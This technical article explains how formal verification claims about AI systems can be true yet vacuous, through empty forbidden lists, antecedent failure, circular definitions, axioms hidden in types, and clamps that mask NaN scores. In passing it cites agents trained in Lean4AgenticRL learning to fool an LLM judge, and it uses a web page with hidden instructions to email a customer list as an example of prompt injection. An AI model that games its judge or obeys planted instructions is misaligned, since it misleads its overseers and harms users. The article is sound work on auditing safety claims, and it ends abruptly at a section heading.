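# Tautological safety properties: how to tell whether a verification claim constrains anything

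## What a verification claim says, and how a true one can say nothing

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search to establish that a system meets a precise specification. Engineers first applied it to programs in the 1960s, and later to circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. Some developers now offer its results as evidence that an AI system is safe. A proof is attractive because it covers every case, while testing covers only a sample. But a proof can be free of error and still establish only something that is true of every system anyone could have built, including dangerous ones. Such a conclusion is called a tautological property, and it is no evidence about the system at hand because it rules nothing out.

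### Systems, behaviours and properties

A system here is anything that passes through a sequence of states, such as a program, a circuit, or an AI model together with the code around it. Its interface consists of the inputs it can take and the outputs it can give, with a declared range of values for each. A behaviour is one possible run of the system, described only by the events or values that the specification can mention. For example, one behaviour of a controller for two traffic lights at a crossing is an endless list of colour pairs that might begin (red, green), (red, amber), (red, red). The list leaves out the number of cars waiting, so no statement about queues can be true or false of it.

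Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave what is now the standard definition of a property. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends simply repeats its last state for ever) and a property as a set of such sequences. The property holds for a program when all the program's own sequences lie inside that set. If B(M) stands for the behaviours of a system M, and P for the property, the claim is

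B(M) ⊆ P.

"The lights are never both green" is then the set of all sequences in which the pair (green, green) does not appear. A specification is the formal statement of the properties that engineers check the system against.

The larger the set P, the weaker the claim. The largest possible P contains every sequence that the interface permits, so every system with that interface satisfies it. Removing behaviours from a system can never make it violate a property it already satisfies, and a model with no behaviours satisfies every property.

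### Three ways of checking a property

Model checking starts from a formula that expresses the property and a model of the system, which is a finite graph whose points are states and whose arrows are possible steps. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, who helped to invent the method in the early 1980s, describe in *Model Checking* (2009) a computer search of this graph that covers every state and ends either in "true" or in a counterexample, a run that breaks the property. For the crossing, the tool would begin at the starting colours, follow every step the controller can take, and look for (green, green) among the states it reaches. Two lights of three colours have at most nine states between them, but ten lights have up to 59,049. Researchers call this growth state explosion, and it is one reason engineers leave detail out of their models. A result of "true" is therefore a fact about the model,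 and it applies to the real controller only if the model includes everything that controller can do.

Verification tools explain a negative answer with a counterexample, but most give no explanation for a positive one. Kupferman (2006), in *Sanity checks in formal verification*, reported that researchers were increasingly aware that they should be suspicious of positive answers too, since the model or the specification may contain an error.

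Deductive program verification proves a theorem about a program from its text. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), gave the theorem its usual form: if a precondition is true when the program starts, then a postcondition is true when it ends. His worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, and as long as y is no greater than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The proof rests on the equation x = r + y × q. The equation is true at the start, when r is x and q is 0, and each round keeps it true because r decreases by y while y × q increases by y. When the loop stops, r is smaller than y, so it is a proper remainder. The proof covers every pair of non-negative whole numbers, which testing could not do.

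The theorem also covers y = 0. Subtracting zero changes nothing, so the loop never stops, but the theorem is still true because it concerns only what holds when the program ends. Hoare acknowledged that the rules gave no basis for proving that a program finishes.

The same rules let anyone weaken a theorem after proving it. A program that guarantees one postcondition also guarantees whatever follows logically from it, and the theorem still holds under any stricter precondition. Both steps are sound, but at their extremes they produce a postcondition that is true whatever the program returns and a precondition that no input can meet.

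A runtime invariant is checked while the system runs. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, defines an invariant as a formula that is true in all states of all possible runs. Engineers can try to prove in advance that a formula is an invariant, or they can have the system test the formula as it runs. Testing alone establishes only that the formula held in the states that occurred, as far as the test could observe them. But the test needs no model of the component it monitors, which is an advantage when that component is a large neural network.

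A test that can also block an action gives a firmer guarantee, but only for what its rules name. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) studied a system in which a learned component proposes a decision on each request and a small trusted program, the shield, refuses everything on a hand-written list. If the shield receives an accurate description of the request, nothing on the list gets through. The shield does not change the approval rate for unsafe requests that the list omits. Verifying the shield's code does not show that the list is right.

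### "Safety" as a technical word

Researchers sort properties into two classes. A safety property is a claim that nothing bad happens, and a liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport introduced both terms in 1977, in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. He took them from Petri nets, a notation for concurrent processes, where they have different formal meanings.

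Alpern and Schneider defined the distinction precisely. If a run breaks a safety property, then some finite opening stretch of the run already makes it impossible for any continuation to satisfy the property. With a liveness property, every finite opening stretch can be continued in a way that satisfies it. "Never both green" is a safety property, since one moment of double green violates it permanently. "Each light turns green again and again" is a liveness property, since a light that has been red for an hour may still change. A runtime check can therefore catch a breach of a safety property as it happens, but it can never catch a breach of a liveness property.

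Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and they noted that the set of all runs is the only property in both classes. If a run violated a property in both classes, safety would require the run to have an opening stretch that no continuation could repair, but liveness rules out such stretches. A claim that excludes no runs is therefore a safety property by the accepted definition, so a developer can correctly announce that a system provably satisfies a safety property without telling the public anything about how the system behaves.

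A system can also often satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. Two traffic lights stuck on red, for example, satisfy the property that they are never both green. Hillel Wayne writes in the newsletter Computer Things that a system satisfies all safety properties if it "just sits there and does nothing", which is a good rule of thumb with a few exceptions. Alpern and Schneider count "the value of x differs in any two successive states" as a safety property, and a system at rest violates it immediately. An AI system that refuses every request will satisfy most safety properties that anyone would think of writing, so a reader should ask for some claim about what the system still does.

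In the technical sense, a safety property need not have anything to do with harm. The "bad thing" is whatever the person writing the specification chose to exclude, and one of Alpern and Schneider's examples is serving a queue out of order. People who work on AI use "safety" more loosely. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, states that the word has no single concise definition and sorts its uses into safety with respect to the system's states, to adversaries, and to the people who interact with the system. The first group is the closest to the technical sense, and one of its examples is a car that never exceeds the speed limit. A car can satisfy that property and still hit a cyclist while driving slowly.

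Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software in dangerous machinery for nearly 40 years, argued in a column in Communications of the ACM that safety is primarily a property of a whole system and that nobody can assess it for the software alone. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was safe in that launcher but led to an explosion in the Ariane 5. Leveson holds that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent, and reports that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. This is one engineer's experience, and it concerns physical machinery rather than language models, but the logical point doesn't depend on it. Verification establishes that B(M) lies inside P, so the result concerns harm only if somebody wrote P to address harm.

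### How a true claim can be empty

Empty and nearly empty claims are common enough to matter. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 files of Rust programs with contracts (pairs of precondition and postcondition) written by language models. Of the files that the verifier accepted, only 42.3% completed three further checks without a flag. The checks tested whether the contract was trivial, whether it gave the right answers on sample inputs and outputs, and whether it matched a reference contract. A flag is only a reason to investigate, since some flags record just that an attempted proof failed. Even so, the verifier's acceptance did little to establish that a contract was meaningful and correct.

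The clearest case is a claim that is true of every system with the same interface. If a program stores each light's colour in a variable that allows only red, amber and green, then "Each light is always red, amber or green" is true of any controller. P is then the set of all behaviours, and a proof of the claim contains no information about the controller. A contract has the same fault if its postcondition is true whatever the program returns.

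Other claims are true because a condition never arises. "Whenever an ambulance signals, the cross traffic gets a red light" is true in a model that has no ambulances. A statement of the form "if A then B" is false only when A occurs without B, so if A never occurs, the statement is true whatever B is. This is called antecedent failure. It is the most common kind of vacuous pass, and model checking has a dedicated theory for detecting it.

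Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati checked whether each rule on their lists forbade only requests that the underlying policy also refuses, and 12 rules passed trivially because they covered no requests. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, found the same fault in gates, the checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. One gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from the list of genuine ones. A fabricated case from an unknown series of law reports did not fit the pattern, so the gate never examined it and let it pass. Their tests found 47 defective gates in their own code, which had shipped and passed review. This number is not an estimate for other code, but it shows that review can miss many faults of this kind.

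Contradictory assumptions spoil every result that rests on them, whereas antecedent failure spoils one rule and may leave other rules sound. A proof that assumes both that exactly one light is green at every moment and that both lights start on red will establish anything about the crossing, including that cars never collide. With assumptions E, the claim has the form B(M) ∩ E ⊆ P. If no behaviour can satisfy E, the left side is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every P, so the opposite claim would pass too. For a single program, the equivalent is a precondition that no input can meet, and Wang and colleagues point out that any program then passes.

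A claim can also rule something out and still be true of an unsafe variant. "Never both green" is true of a controller that turns one light green the instant the other turns amber, while cars are still in the junction. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example from programming, in which somebody wants a program that sorts a list and the specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The verifier cannot detect this because its input doesn't include the plain-language request. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a specification with a similar flaw, which used a one-way "if" instead of "if and only if" and so also accepted an empty list.

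This kind of emptiness is a matter of degree. Almost every useful property is true of some bad system, and "never both green" is useful for traffic lights even though it permits a broken bulb. A claim becomes misleading when a developer cites it as protection against a harm that it permits. *Intent Formalization* says that a good specification should reject incorrect implementations, especially those with mistakes that people and AI systems naturally make.

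Finally, the definition of "safe" may be circular. "The controller never gives an unsafe green" is true of every controller if an unsafe green is defined as one that the controller's own check refuses. This is much harder to notice when the definition is spread over two documents and a configuration file. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call self-attestation, in which the criterion is strict but the party being judged supplies the value it is applied to. In one instance from their own software, a test of a platform's installation policy queried a stand-in instead of the platform. Requiring that the thing checked be present repairs many vacuous checks, but it doesn't help here because nothing is missing. The check has to use a value that the judged party cannot control.

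### An AI system behind a gateway

Traffic lights run forever, so we can't list all their behaviours, but we can list those of a smaller system handling a single request. In this system, an AI proposes one of four actions: read, write, send or stop. A scorer gives the request a risk score, which the system labels low or high, and a gateway then allows or blocks the request. Each behaviour is a combination of action, label and outcome, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations.

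| Proposed action | Low risk, allowed | Low risk, blocked | High risk, allowed | High risk, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| write | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| send | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| stop | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

Any set of these combinations is a property, so there are 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 properties. For example, "a stop is never blocked" is the set of all combinations except 14 and 16. A gateway that allows everything satisfies this property, and one that blocks everything violates it as soon as the AI proposes to stop. How the scorer computes its number and the rule inside the gateway determine which combinations can occur, and both may differ between two systems with this same interface.

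Suppose that a developer offers five claims about such a system as evidence that it is safe, each with a proof or a runtime check behind it:

- (A) The score lies between 0 and 1.
- (B) Every action is one of the four.
- (C) A high-risk request is never allowed.
- (D) A high-risk send is never allowed.
- (E) Every request is labelled low risk.

Claim A is about the score, which is not in the table. Claims B to E are about only the action, the label and the outcome.

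## Finding out exactly what was proved

A developer who announces "we have formally verified that our agent is safe" is summarising a theorem, and the verification tool checked only the theorem. The first step in judging the claim is therefore to obtain the theorem and read it. This takes patience with definitions, but much less expertise than following the proof, which a reader can usually rely on the machine to check.

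### From the announcement to the theorem

The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the formal statement. This is the exact theorem, contract or formula in the file that the tool processed, for a named version of the code. A paraphrase in a blog post is no substitute.
2. Unfold the definitions. Replace every defined word in the statement with its definition, and go on until only basic notions and the system's own inputs and outputs remain.
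3. List what the statement takes for granted. Include its hypotheses, conditions hidden inside types, axioms, and anything the developer told the tool to accept without proof.
4. Mark what the statement covers, whether that is certain functions, one build of the program, or a model. For a model, find out who or what derived it from the code.
5. Write the result as a plain sentence and set it beside the developer's sentence. Any word in the developer's version that has no counterpart in the theorem has no proof behind it.

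The same steps work for model checking, where the statement is a formula about a model, and for a runtime check, where the statement is the test that the monitor runs. Claim C is that the gateway never allows a high-risk request. Unfolding "high-risk" leads to the scorer's code, where it might mean that the scorer returned a number above 0.8. The plain sentence is then "The gateway never allows a request that the scorer rated above 0.8". This could be worth knowing, but it no longer mentions risk, so the developer needs other evidence that dangerous requests get high scores.

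In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) proposes dropping the phrase "formally verified software" and speaking instead of verifying particular properties of a particular thing. Keles argues that when proofs took experts years, readers could assume that nobody had spent those years on a trivial property, because reputations depended on the result. AI systems now produce proofs in bulk, so that assumption is no longer justified.

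### Two theorems with the same name

Lean is a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. A small program inside it, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. The Lean code below describes an agent as a function that takes a text request and returns one of the four actions from the gateway example.

```lean
inductive Action where
  | read | write | send | stop

def forbidden : List Action := []

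def Safe (agent : String → Action) : Prop :=
  ∀ request, agent request ∉ forbidden

theorem agent_is_safe (agent : String → Action) : Safe agent := by
  intro request
  simp [forbidden]
```

The last two lines are the proof, which is correct but establishes little. Unfolded, `Safe agent` means that, for every request, the agent's action is not in the list `forbidden`. That list is empty (`[]`), perhaps because the developer meant to fill it in later. Nothing is in an empty list, so the statement reduces to "true".

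The form of the theorem is another clue that the property is tautological. `agent` stands for any function from text to actions, without conditions, so the theorem also covers a function that answers every request with `send`. This clue disappears if the developer states the theorem only for the deployed agent, but unfolding the definitions still ends at "true".

Suppose a colleague notices the gap and puts `send` on the list. The old proof now fails, as it should, since some agents do send. The developer might repair it like this:

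```lean
def forbidden : List Action := [.send]

structure TrustedAgent where
  act     : String → Action
  aligned : ∀ request, act request ∉ forbidden

theorem agent_is_safe (agent : TrustedAgent) :
    ∀ request, agent.act request ∉ forbidden :=
  agent.aligned
```

The conclusion now has content, because it rules out sending. But a `TrustedAgent` consists of a function and a proof that the function never returns a forbidden action. Every `TrustedAgent` therefore already contains a proof of the conclusion, and the theorem's proof only extracts it. A quick reader would miss this because the hypothesis is inside the type, not visible in the statement, and the theorem uses no axioms.

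Packaging a condition with a function is a respectable technique, but the condition still has to be proved where somebody builds a `TrustedAgent` from the deployed model. A real proof there would be evidence that the model meets the condition. If the developer instead added an axiom that the model never sends, Lean will list that axiom for the theorem about the deployed model, but not for `agent_is_safe`. If nobody ever built a `TrustedAgent`, `agent_is_safe` applies to no actual system.

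### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker certifies that a statement follows from certain definitions and axioms. It cannot establish whether the model represents the implementation or whether the specification expresses what people want, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec*.

Tolmach and Klaus take their example of the first problem from SysMoBench, a test of how well language models write formal models of real software. The SysMoBench team asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to model how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent. Claude returned essentially the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. We might learn something about Raft from a proof about that model, but a bug in Etcd's code would not affect the proof. Where a model can run as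 a program, Tolmach and Klaus suggest giving it and the real software the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This catches some mismatches with little effort, but cannot prove that there are none.

A proof's trusted base is everything the proof assumes to be correct. It includes the definitions in the statement, the axioms, the checker, any translation from code to model, and often the compiler and the processor. Faults in the trusted base have undermined even widely admired proofs. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, describes two bugs in verified parts of CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. One was missed because the specification was incomplete, the other because an axiom was invalid. The survey also describes seL4, an operating-system kernel for which researchers proved that information moves through storage only as the security policy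 permits. Five years after that proof, the discovery of Spectre, a processor flaw that leaks information, showed that real machines violate this property.

A trusted base can be far smaller than the proof that rests on it. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal, the reference code for the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. A sceptic can check the trusted lines without reading the proof, though that is still a lot to read. The fourth step matters here too because, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers a program built around the library for one-to-one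 sessions and messaging, and leaves out the rest of libsignal.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Keles describes the property as freedom from crashes, so calling the libraries "verified" would greatly overstate what was proved. Working on compiled code removes the compiler from the trusted base but adds a formal description of the machine and of how Linux runs a process. Keles credits both companies with stating their limitations and their trusted base.

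### Checking the axioms and the statement

An unsound checker can accept a false statement, and running a second, independent checker protects against that. A second checker does not help detect an empty theorem, because the theorem is true and a sound checker should accept it.

The Lean command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a theorem depends on, and is the usual check against a false proof. Three axioms are standard. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty type, and `Quot.sound` lets it treat equivalent objects as equal. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. A common one is `sorryAx`, which appears when a proof relies on `sorry`, the placeholder programmers write where a proof is missing.

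*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a Lean function for extracting part of a text whose logical definition and compiled code disagreed. Given an extremely large position, the logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. A proof could combine both results through `native_decide`, a command that accepts the result of running compiled code, and conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and `#print axioms` revealed the use of `native_decide` by listing a fourth axiom that the command had added. Lean's developers have since fixed the mismatch.

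The `#print axioms` command can miss problems. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) asked the Lean community what should count as a verified proof, and the replies included a history of known exploits. In 2023 one user used Lean's own programming features to tamper with its records and build a proof of "false" that the command did not reveal. In 2025 another user found a soundness bug in the kernel, since repaired. A careful auditor therefore exports the finished proof and rechecks it with a separate kernel.

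Other tools, such as SafeVerify and Comparator, check that a submission proves the original theorem rather than an altered one. They start from a challenge file, in which someone trustworthy has written the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, shows how a theorem's meaning can change while its text stays the same. In ordinary Lean mathematics, `IsGreatest` means that a number belongs to a set and that no member is larger. If a submission redefines it to mean only that the number belongs to the set, a theorem about the greatest element reads the same but is much weaker. Lwin's system rejects new definitions that change what the names in a theorem refer to.

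Lwin also reports that, on 100 proof tasks from existing software projects, the system running GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort solved all 100 under the benchmark's rules but only 88 when proofs could use just the three standard axioms. The agent may not be at fault for the other 12, because a proof can inherit `sorryAx` or compiled-code axioms from a project's own lemmas. A reader who sees only "100 out of 100" would not know that some of those theorems rest on something unproved.

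Both versions of `agent_is_safe` would pass all these tools' checks if a trusted person had written them into the challenge file. Lwin adds a reviewer to catch such problems, a fresh AI session that looks for vacuous and circular constructions without seeing the first agent's working. That is sensible, but the reviewer's result is a judgement and lacks the certainty of a kernel check.

### The libcrux dispute

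In 2026, a public dispute over the cryptographic library libcrux raised most of these questions. Libcrux includes Rust implementations of ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for signing messages, both meant to withstand quantum computers. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes marketing that said libcrux "has been formally verified" and offered "the highest level of assurance".

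The company behind the library was called Cryspen when the dispute began, but current versions of some of the critical texts say "CE Labs" throughout. CE Labs is a cryptographic engineering spin-off that Cryspen introduced in June in *Announcing CE Labs* (2026). Cryspen has since renamed itself pereq.

Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in code that had no proofs. One of these caused real decryption failures in Signal, and another could make a counter pass its maximum and start again, so that the program encrypted two messages with a number it should use only once. These nine bugs don't contradict any theorem, but calling a whole library "verified" gives the impression that the proofs cover all of its code. Marking which code they cover would have corrected that impression.

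The remaining four were in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) explains three of them, all in ML-KEM. To save space, ML-KEM shrinks numbers and later expands them. Expansion multiplies a number y by 3329, divides by 2<sup>d</sup> and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program that can only round down gets the same result by adding half the divisor, 2<sup>d−1</sup>, before dividing. The specification added 1664, which is right for shrinking, where the divisor is 3329. For d = 4 and y = 1, the standard gives 208 and the specification gives 312. The two disagree on every input for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10. The article says the same of d = 11, but there they agree on some inputs, such as 0.

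The second mistake was in the specification of encryption, which omitted the step that converts a polynomial back from a transformed representation before adding it to others. The third was a lemma that every 12-bit number, from 0 to 4095, fits in a single bit. Kobeissi's fourth case is in ML-DSA, where a wrong specification of multiplication undermined proofs about a version that uses faster processor instructions.

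In the first two ML-KEM cases the Rust code was right and the specification was wrong. A serious attempt to prove that the code met the specification should have failed and revealed the error. According to Symbolic Software, nobody made one, because the build was configured so that the proof tool, F*, accepted the relevant modules without checking them. The false lemma also went unchecked. Its module was on a list of slow modules that the build skipped by default, and no automated run turned the checks on. The project's status table still had "yes" under correctness for that module.

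Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, had replied to the first round of criticism on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Bhargavan concedes that not all of libcrux is verified, that the guarantees extend only to the verified modules, and that users must also trust F*, the Rust compiler, the system libraries and hax, the tool that translates Rust for F*. Bhargavan advises anyone concerned about side-channel attacks, which exploit such things as timing, to talk to the company before using the library. Bhargavan also reports on HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source. In nine years its team twice found bugs in specifications, while users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. This is good evidence that verification removes bugs from the code people apply it to.

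The reply also said that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software published its three examples the same day. Both sides have a point because they define "bug" differently. None of the three examples shows faulty code that passed a completed proof. But Bhargavan also wrote that every change to the code must pass verification again, which is hard to reconcile with a build that skips slow modules. Symbolic Software sells audits and writes with open hostility, but it cites files, line numbers and counterexamples that anyone can check. A security advisory from the libcrux project, GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the fixed issues.

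Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code. Both projects have the same types of failure, but they differ considerably in how they document the limits of their proofs, whether they run the proofs automatically, and how clearly they explain what the proofs cover.

### When the translation loses something

Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) later examined hax itself. F* cannot read Rust, so hax translates a Rust program into F* in 35 stages, and no proof shows that these stages preserve the program's meaning. Kobeissi wrote five demonstration programs that compile, pass functional tests and go through hax without a warning, although each has a security gap that the proofs do not reveal. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reports that three of the five passed full verification. The other two hit an unrelated limitation of F*, and projects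 that use hax often set F* to accept such modules unchecked.

One of the three implements ChaCha20, a cipher that scrambles data by rotating the bits of 32-bit numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The F* library that comes with hax declares that a rotation takes a number and returns a number of the same size, and it gives no postcondition, so F* cannot distinguish a rotation by 16 places from a rotation by 15. Kobeissi's program is correct, but a weak cipher with every rotation amount off by one would also pass.

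Another program passed because the model differs from the software that customers run. In the F* model, an addition that exceeds the maximum stops the program. Rust does the same in test builds, but in release builds the result silently wraps round to a wrong value, which the model doesn't account for. The remaining program passed because it included an assumption that contradicted its own code.

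These constructed demonstrations do not show that a deployed library has the same faults. Symbolic Software also found that hax gives real guarantees for plain arithmetic and fixed-length loops, where F* rejected code that broke its postcondition. According to the article, closing two of the gaps would require translating from a lower-level form of Rust, as the tool Aeneas does. Cryspen has since released hax 0.4, which can translate Rust into Lean through Aeneas.

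### Lean around a language model

Some researchers now apply proof tools to AI agents, whose central component has no specification. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's task as a graph of steps, each with a precondition and a postcondition. Lean checks that earlier steps supply whatever each step requires. For example, the check fails if a step reads a data field that no earlier step produces. Across two benchmarks and five language models, workflows that passed the check outperformed those that failed by 11.94% on average.

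The result depends on an assumption that the paper names *LLMExec*. For a step v with precondition *pre* and postcondition *post*, and any state of affairs Π, it reads:

Π ⊨ *pre* ⇒ ∃ Π′ = LLM(v, Π) such that Π′ ⊨ *post*

The paper openly assumes that if the precondition holds, the language model can carry out the step so that the postcondition holds afterwards. It defends this assumption on the ground that language models usually do short tasks well. But a safety claim needs the stronger assumption that the model always will. The assumption also covers the language model's behaviour, which is what a safety claim would be about.

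Suppose the first step of a workflow is "check the message for private data", with the postcondition "the message is clean", and the second step is "send the message", with the same phrase as its precondition. Lean can confirm that the two conditions match. It would also confirm this if the first step approved every message, because for a condition with no precise definition, Lean checks little more than that the variable exists. A language model usually writes the conditions too, from the plain-language instructions. For step five of the procedure, the plain sentence would be "If every step does what its label describes, no step starts without what it needs".

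Wang, Huang and colleagues then test the assumption on individual runs. Lean or ordinary code evaluates the conditions that have exact definitions, such as whether an output fits a given data format. Another language model judges the conditions stated only in prose, so those verdicts are only as reliable as that model.

The successor system uses such verdicts to train agents. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) give an agent a positive or negative reward for each stage of a task, depending on whether the stage's postcondition holds at the end. They expect agents to learn to fool the judge, for instance by rerunning the same test to look persistent, so they limit the weight of the stage rewards and add penalties that code can check. The larger of their two models scored 77.3% on TerminalBench-2.1, a test of command-line work, which is evidence that the rewards help train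 capable agents. They count a stage as "verified" when its postcondition holds, but when the postcondition exists only in prose, a language model judges whether it holds.

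## Properties guaranteed by types, ranges and normalisation

Once a reader has reduced a claim to a plain sentence, the next step is to find out which part of the system makes it true. Sometimes a type declaration or a single line of arithmetic is enough, so the claim is true by construction and would hold with any other AI model in place. Such guarantees are useful because later code can rely on getting a number between 0 and 1 or an action it can handle, but they are not evidence that the number is right or the action wise.

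### Bounds that hold for any model

The last layer of a neural network usually produces raw numbers of any size. To turn a raw number z into something like a probability, developers often apply the sigmoid function:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

For any real z, e<sup>−z</sup> is positive, so the denominator of the sigmoid 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) is greater than 1 and its output lies strictly between 0 and 1. This holds for every input and any network weights (the numbers a network learns in training), because the argument uses neither.

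*Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (You, Kuehlkamp and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed price. The controller combines risk signals from simulated market participants and uses a sigmoid, σ, to give each participant a trust score. Acting on one's stated beliefs and seeking profit rationally raise the score, while suspicious coordination and destabilising trades lower it. The paper lists the range it expects for each feature, for ordinary traders and for attackers. If we take the midpoints of those ranges and set every weight to 2, a trader scores σ(2.4) = 0.92 and an attacker σ(−1.95) = 0.12. With every weight set to −2, the trader scores 0.08 and the attacker 0.88, so the controller relies mainly on attackers. The sigmoid keeps the scores between 0 and 1 in both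 cases. The evidence that the paper's actual score works comes from tests, in which it detected 72% of adversarial participants.

The softmax function does the same job for a choice among several options. It turns raw numbers z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>n</sub> into

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>) / (exp(z<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(z<sub>n</sub>)).

Every term is positive and the denominator is the sum of the numerators, so the results are positive and add up to 1. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions to email a customer list, and a model must choose between read, write, send and stop. A sensible model might produce the raw numbers 2, 0, −3 and 3, which give "send" a probability of 0.002. A harmful model might produce 0, 0, 5 and −2, which give "send" a probability of 0.99. Both outputs are valid probability distributions.

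A clamp, min(1, max(0, z)), is cruder and replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. If a scorer produces −0.3 for a question about the weather and 1.7 for a request to delete the backups, the clamp returns 0 and 1. If a harmful scorer swaps the two numbers, the clamp returns 1 and 0. Claim A, that the score lies between 0 and 1, holds in both cases.

Properties other than ranges can be true by construction. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) describes a trust score for skills, the add-ons that third parties write for AI agents, and proves that additional positive evidence never reduces it. This follows from the formula, because raising one term of a sum with no negative weights cannot lower the total. A score that gave every skill 0.5 would also have this property. The theorem implies that even fake positive reviews never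 lower a skill's score. Bhardwaj's benchmark is better evidence for the tool as a whole. The tool flagged none of 270 harmless skills and, judging by the reported scores, about 93% of 270 malicious ones.

Claim B, that every action is one of the four, is true because of the type `Action`, like the claim that a traffic light is always red, amber or green. Lean rejects any agent that could return anything else. A model that stops when it encounters the hidden instructions satisfies claim B, and so does one that sends the customer list.

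### When a runtime check can still fire

Suppose the developer also checks that each score is within range as the system runs, and reports ten million checks without a violation. If the check comes directly after a correct clamp, no score could have failed it. But real code differs from the formula in ways that sometimes make such a check fail. A failure then reveals a fault in the system, though never a bad judgement by the model.

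One source of faults is floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to represent fractions. It includes a special value, NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as dividing infinity by infinity. The proof about the sigmoid covers only real numbers, and NaN isn't one. A programmer may write the sigmoid as exp(z) / (1 + exp(z)), which is the same function in algebra. At z = 800, however, exp(z) is too large for a 64-bit number and becomes infinity, so the quotient is NaN. The original formula returns 1 there. (It also returns exactly 1 at z = 40, because of rounding, so a check that scores are strictly below 1 would fire on a healthy score.)

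Testing whether NaN is greater or less than a number always gives false, so a range check rejects it. Without that check, the system would label the request low risk, because the test "score above 0.8" is also false. But a clamp applied before the check can hide the NaN. In Python, `min(1.0, max(0.0, z))` returns 0.0 when z is NaN, since `max` keeps its first argument unless another one is greater. The score is then treated as the lowest possible risk and passes every later check. With the arguments of `max` swapped, the same line returns 1.0. The range check has to come before the clamp to catch a NaN.

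A proof may cover only the steps after such faults occur. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes a Lean type for scores with 10,001 values from 0 to 1. Its pipeline is designed to compute scores in floating point and round them to these values, because Lean's proof tools need exact numbers. Rounding adds an error of at most 0.01 percentage points, but if the original score is wrong, the proofs will be about the wrong number.

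A runtime range check can also catch a missing clamp. You and colleagues state that each participant's risk signal lies between 0 and 1. The signal is the average of three terms, and the third is the participant's contribution to the price deviation divided by a constant ε. The formula replaces negative values of this term with 0 but sets no upper limit, so the stated range holds only if the contribution is never much larger than ε. With terms of 0.9, 0.8 and 2.5, the signal would be 1.4.

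Parsing errors matter when a language model supplies the value as text. If a model that judges risk replies "8/10" and the program reads 8, a range check catches the error. If the model replies "0.9" because it is using a scale from 0 to 10, the check passes and the program treats a very low risk as a high one. A parser also has to convert the model's text into one of the four actions, but the text might be "delete everything". If the parser raises an error, the developer can count the errors to see how often the model asks for something unavailable. If it silently substitutes "read", claim B stays true but the developer doesn't find out about these requests. Python doesn't enforce declared types at run time, so a variable labelled `Action` can hold any text, and a membership check on it can fail.

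### The havoc test

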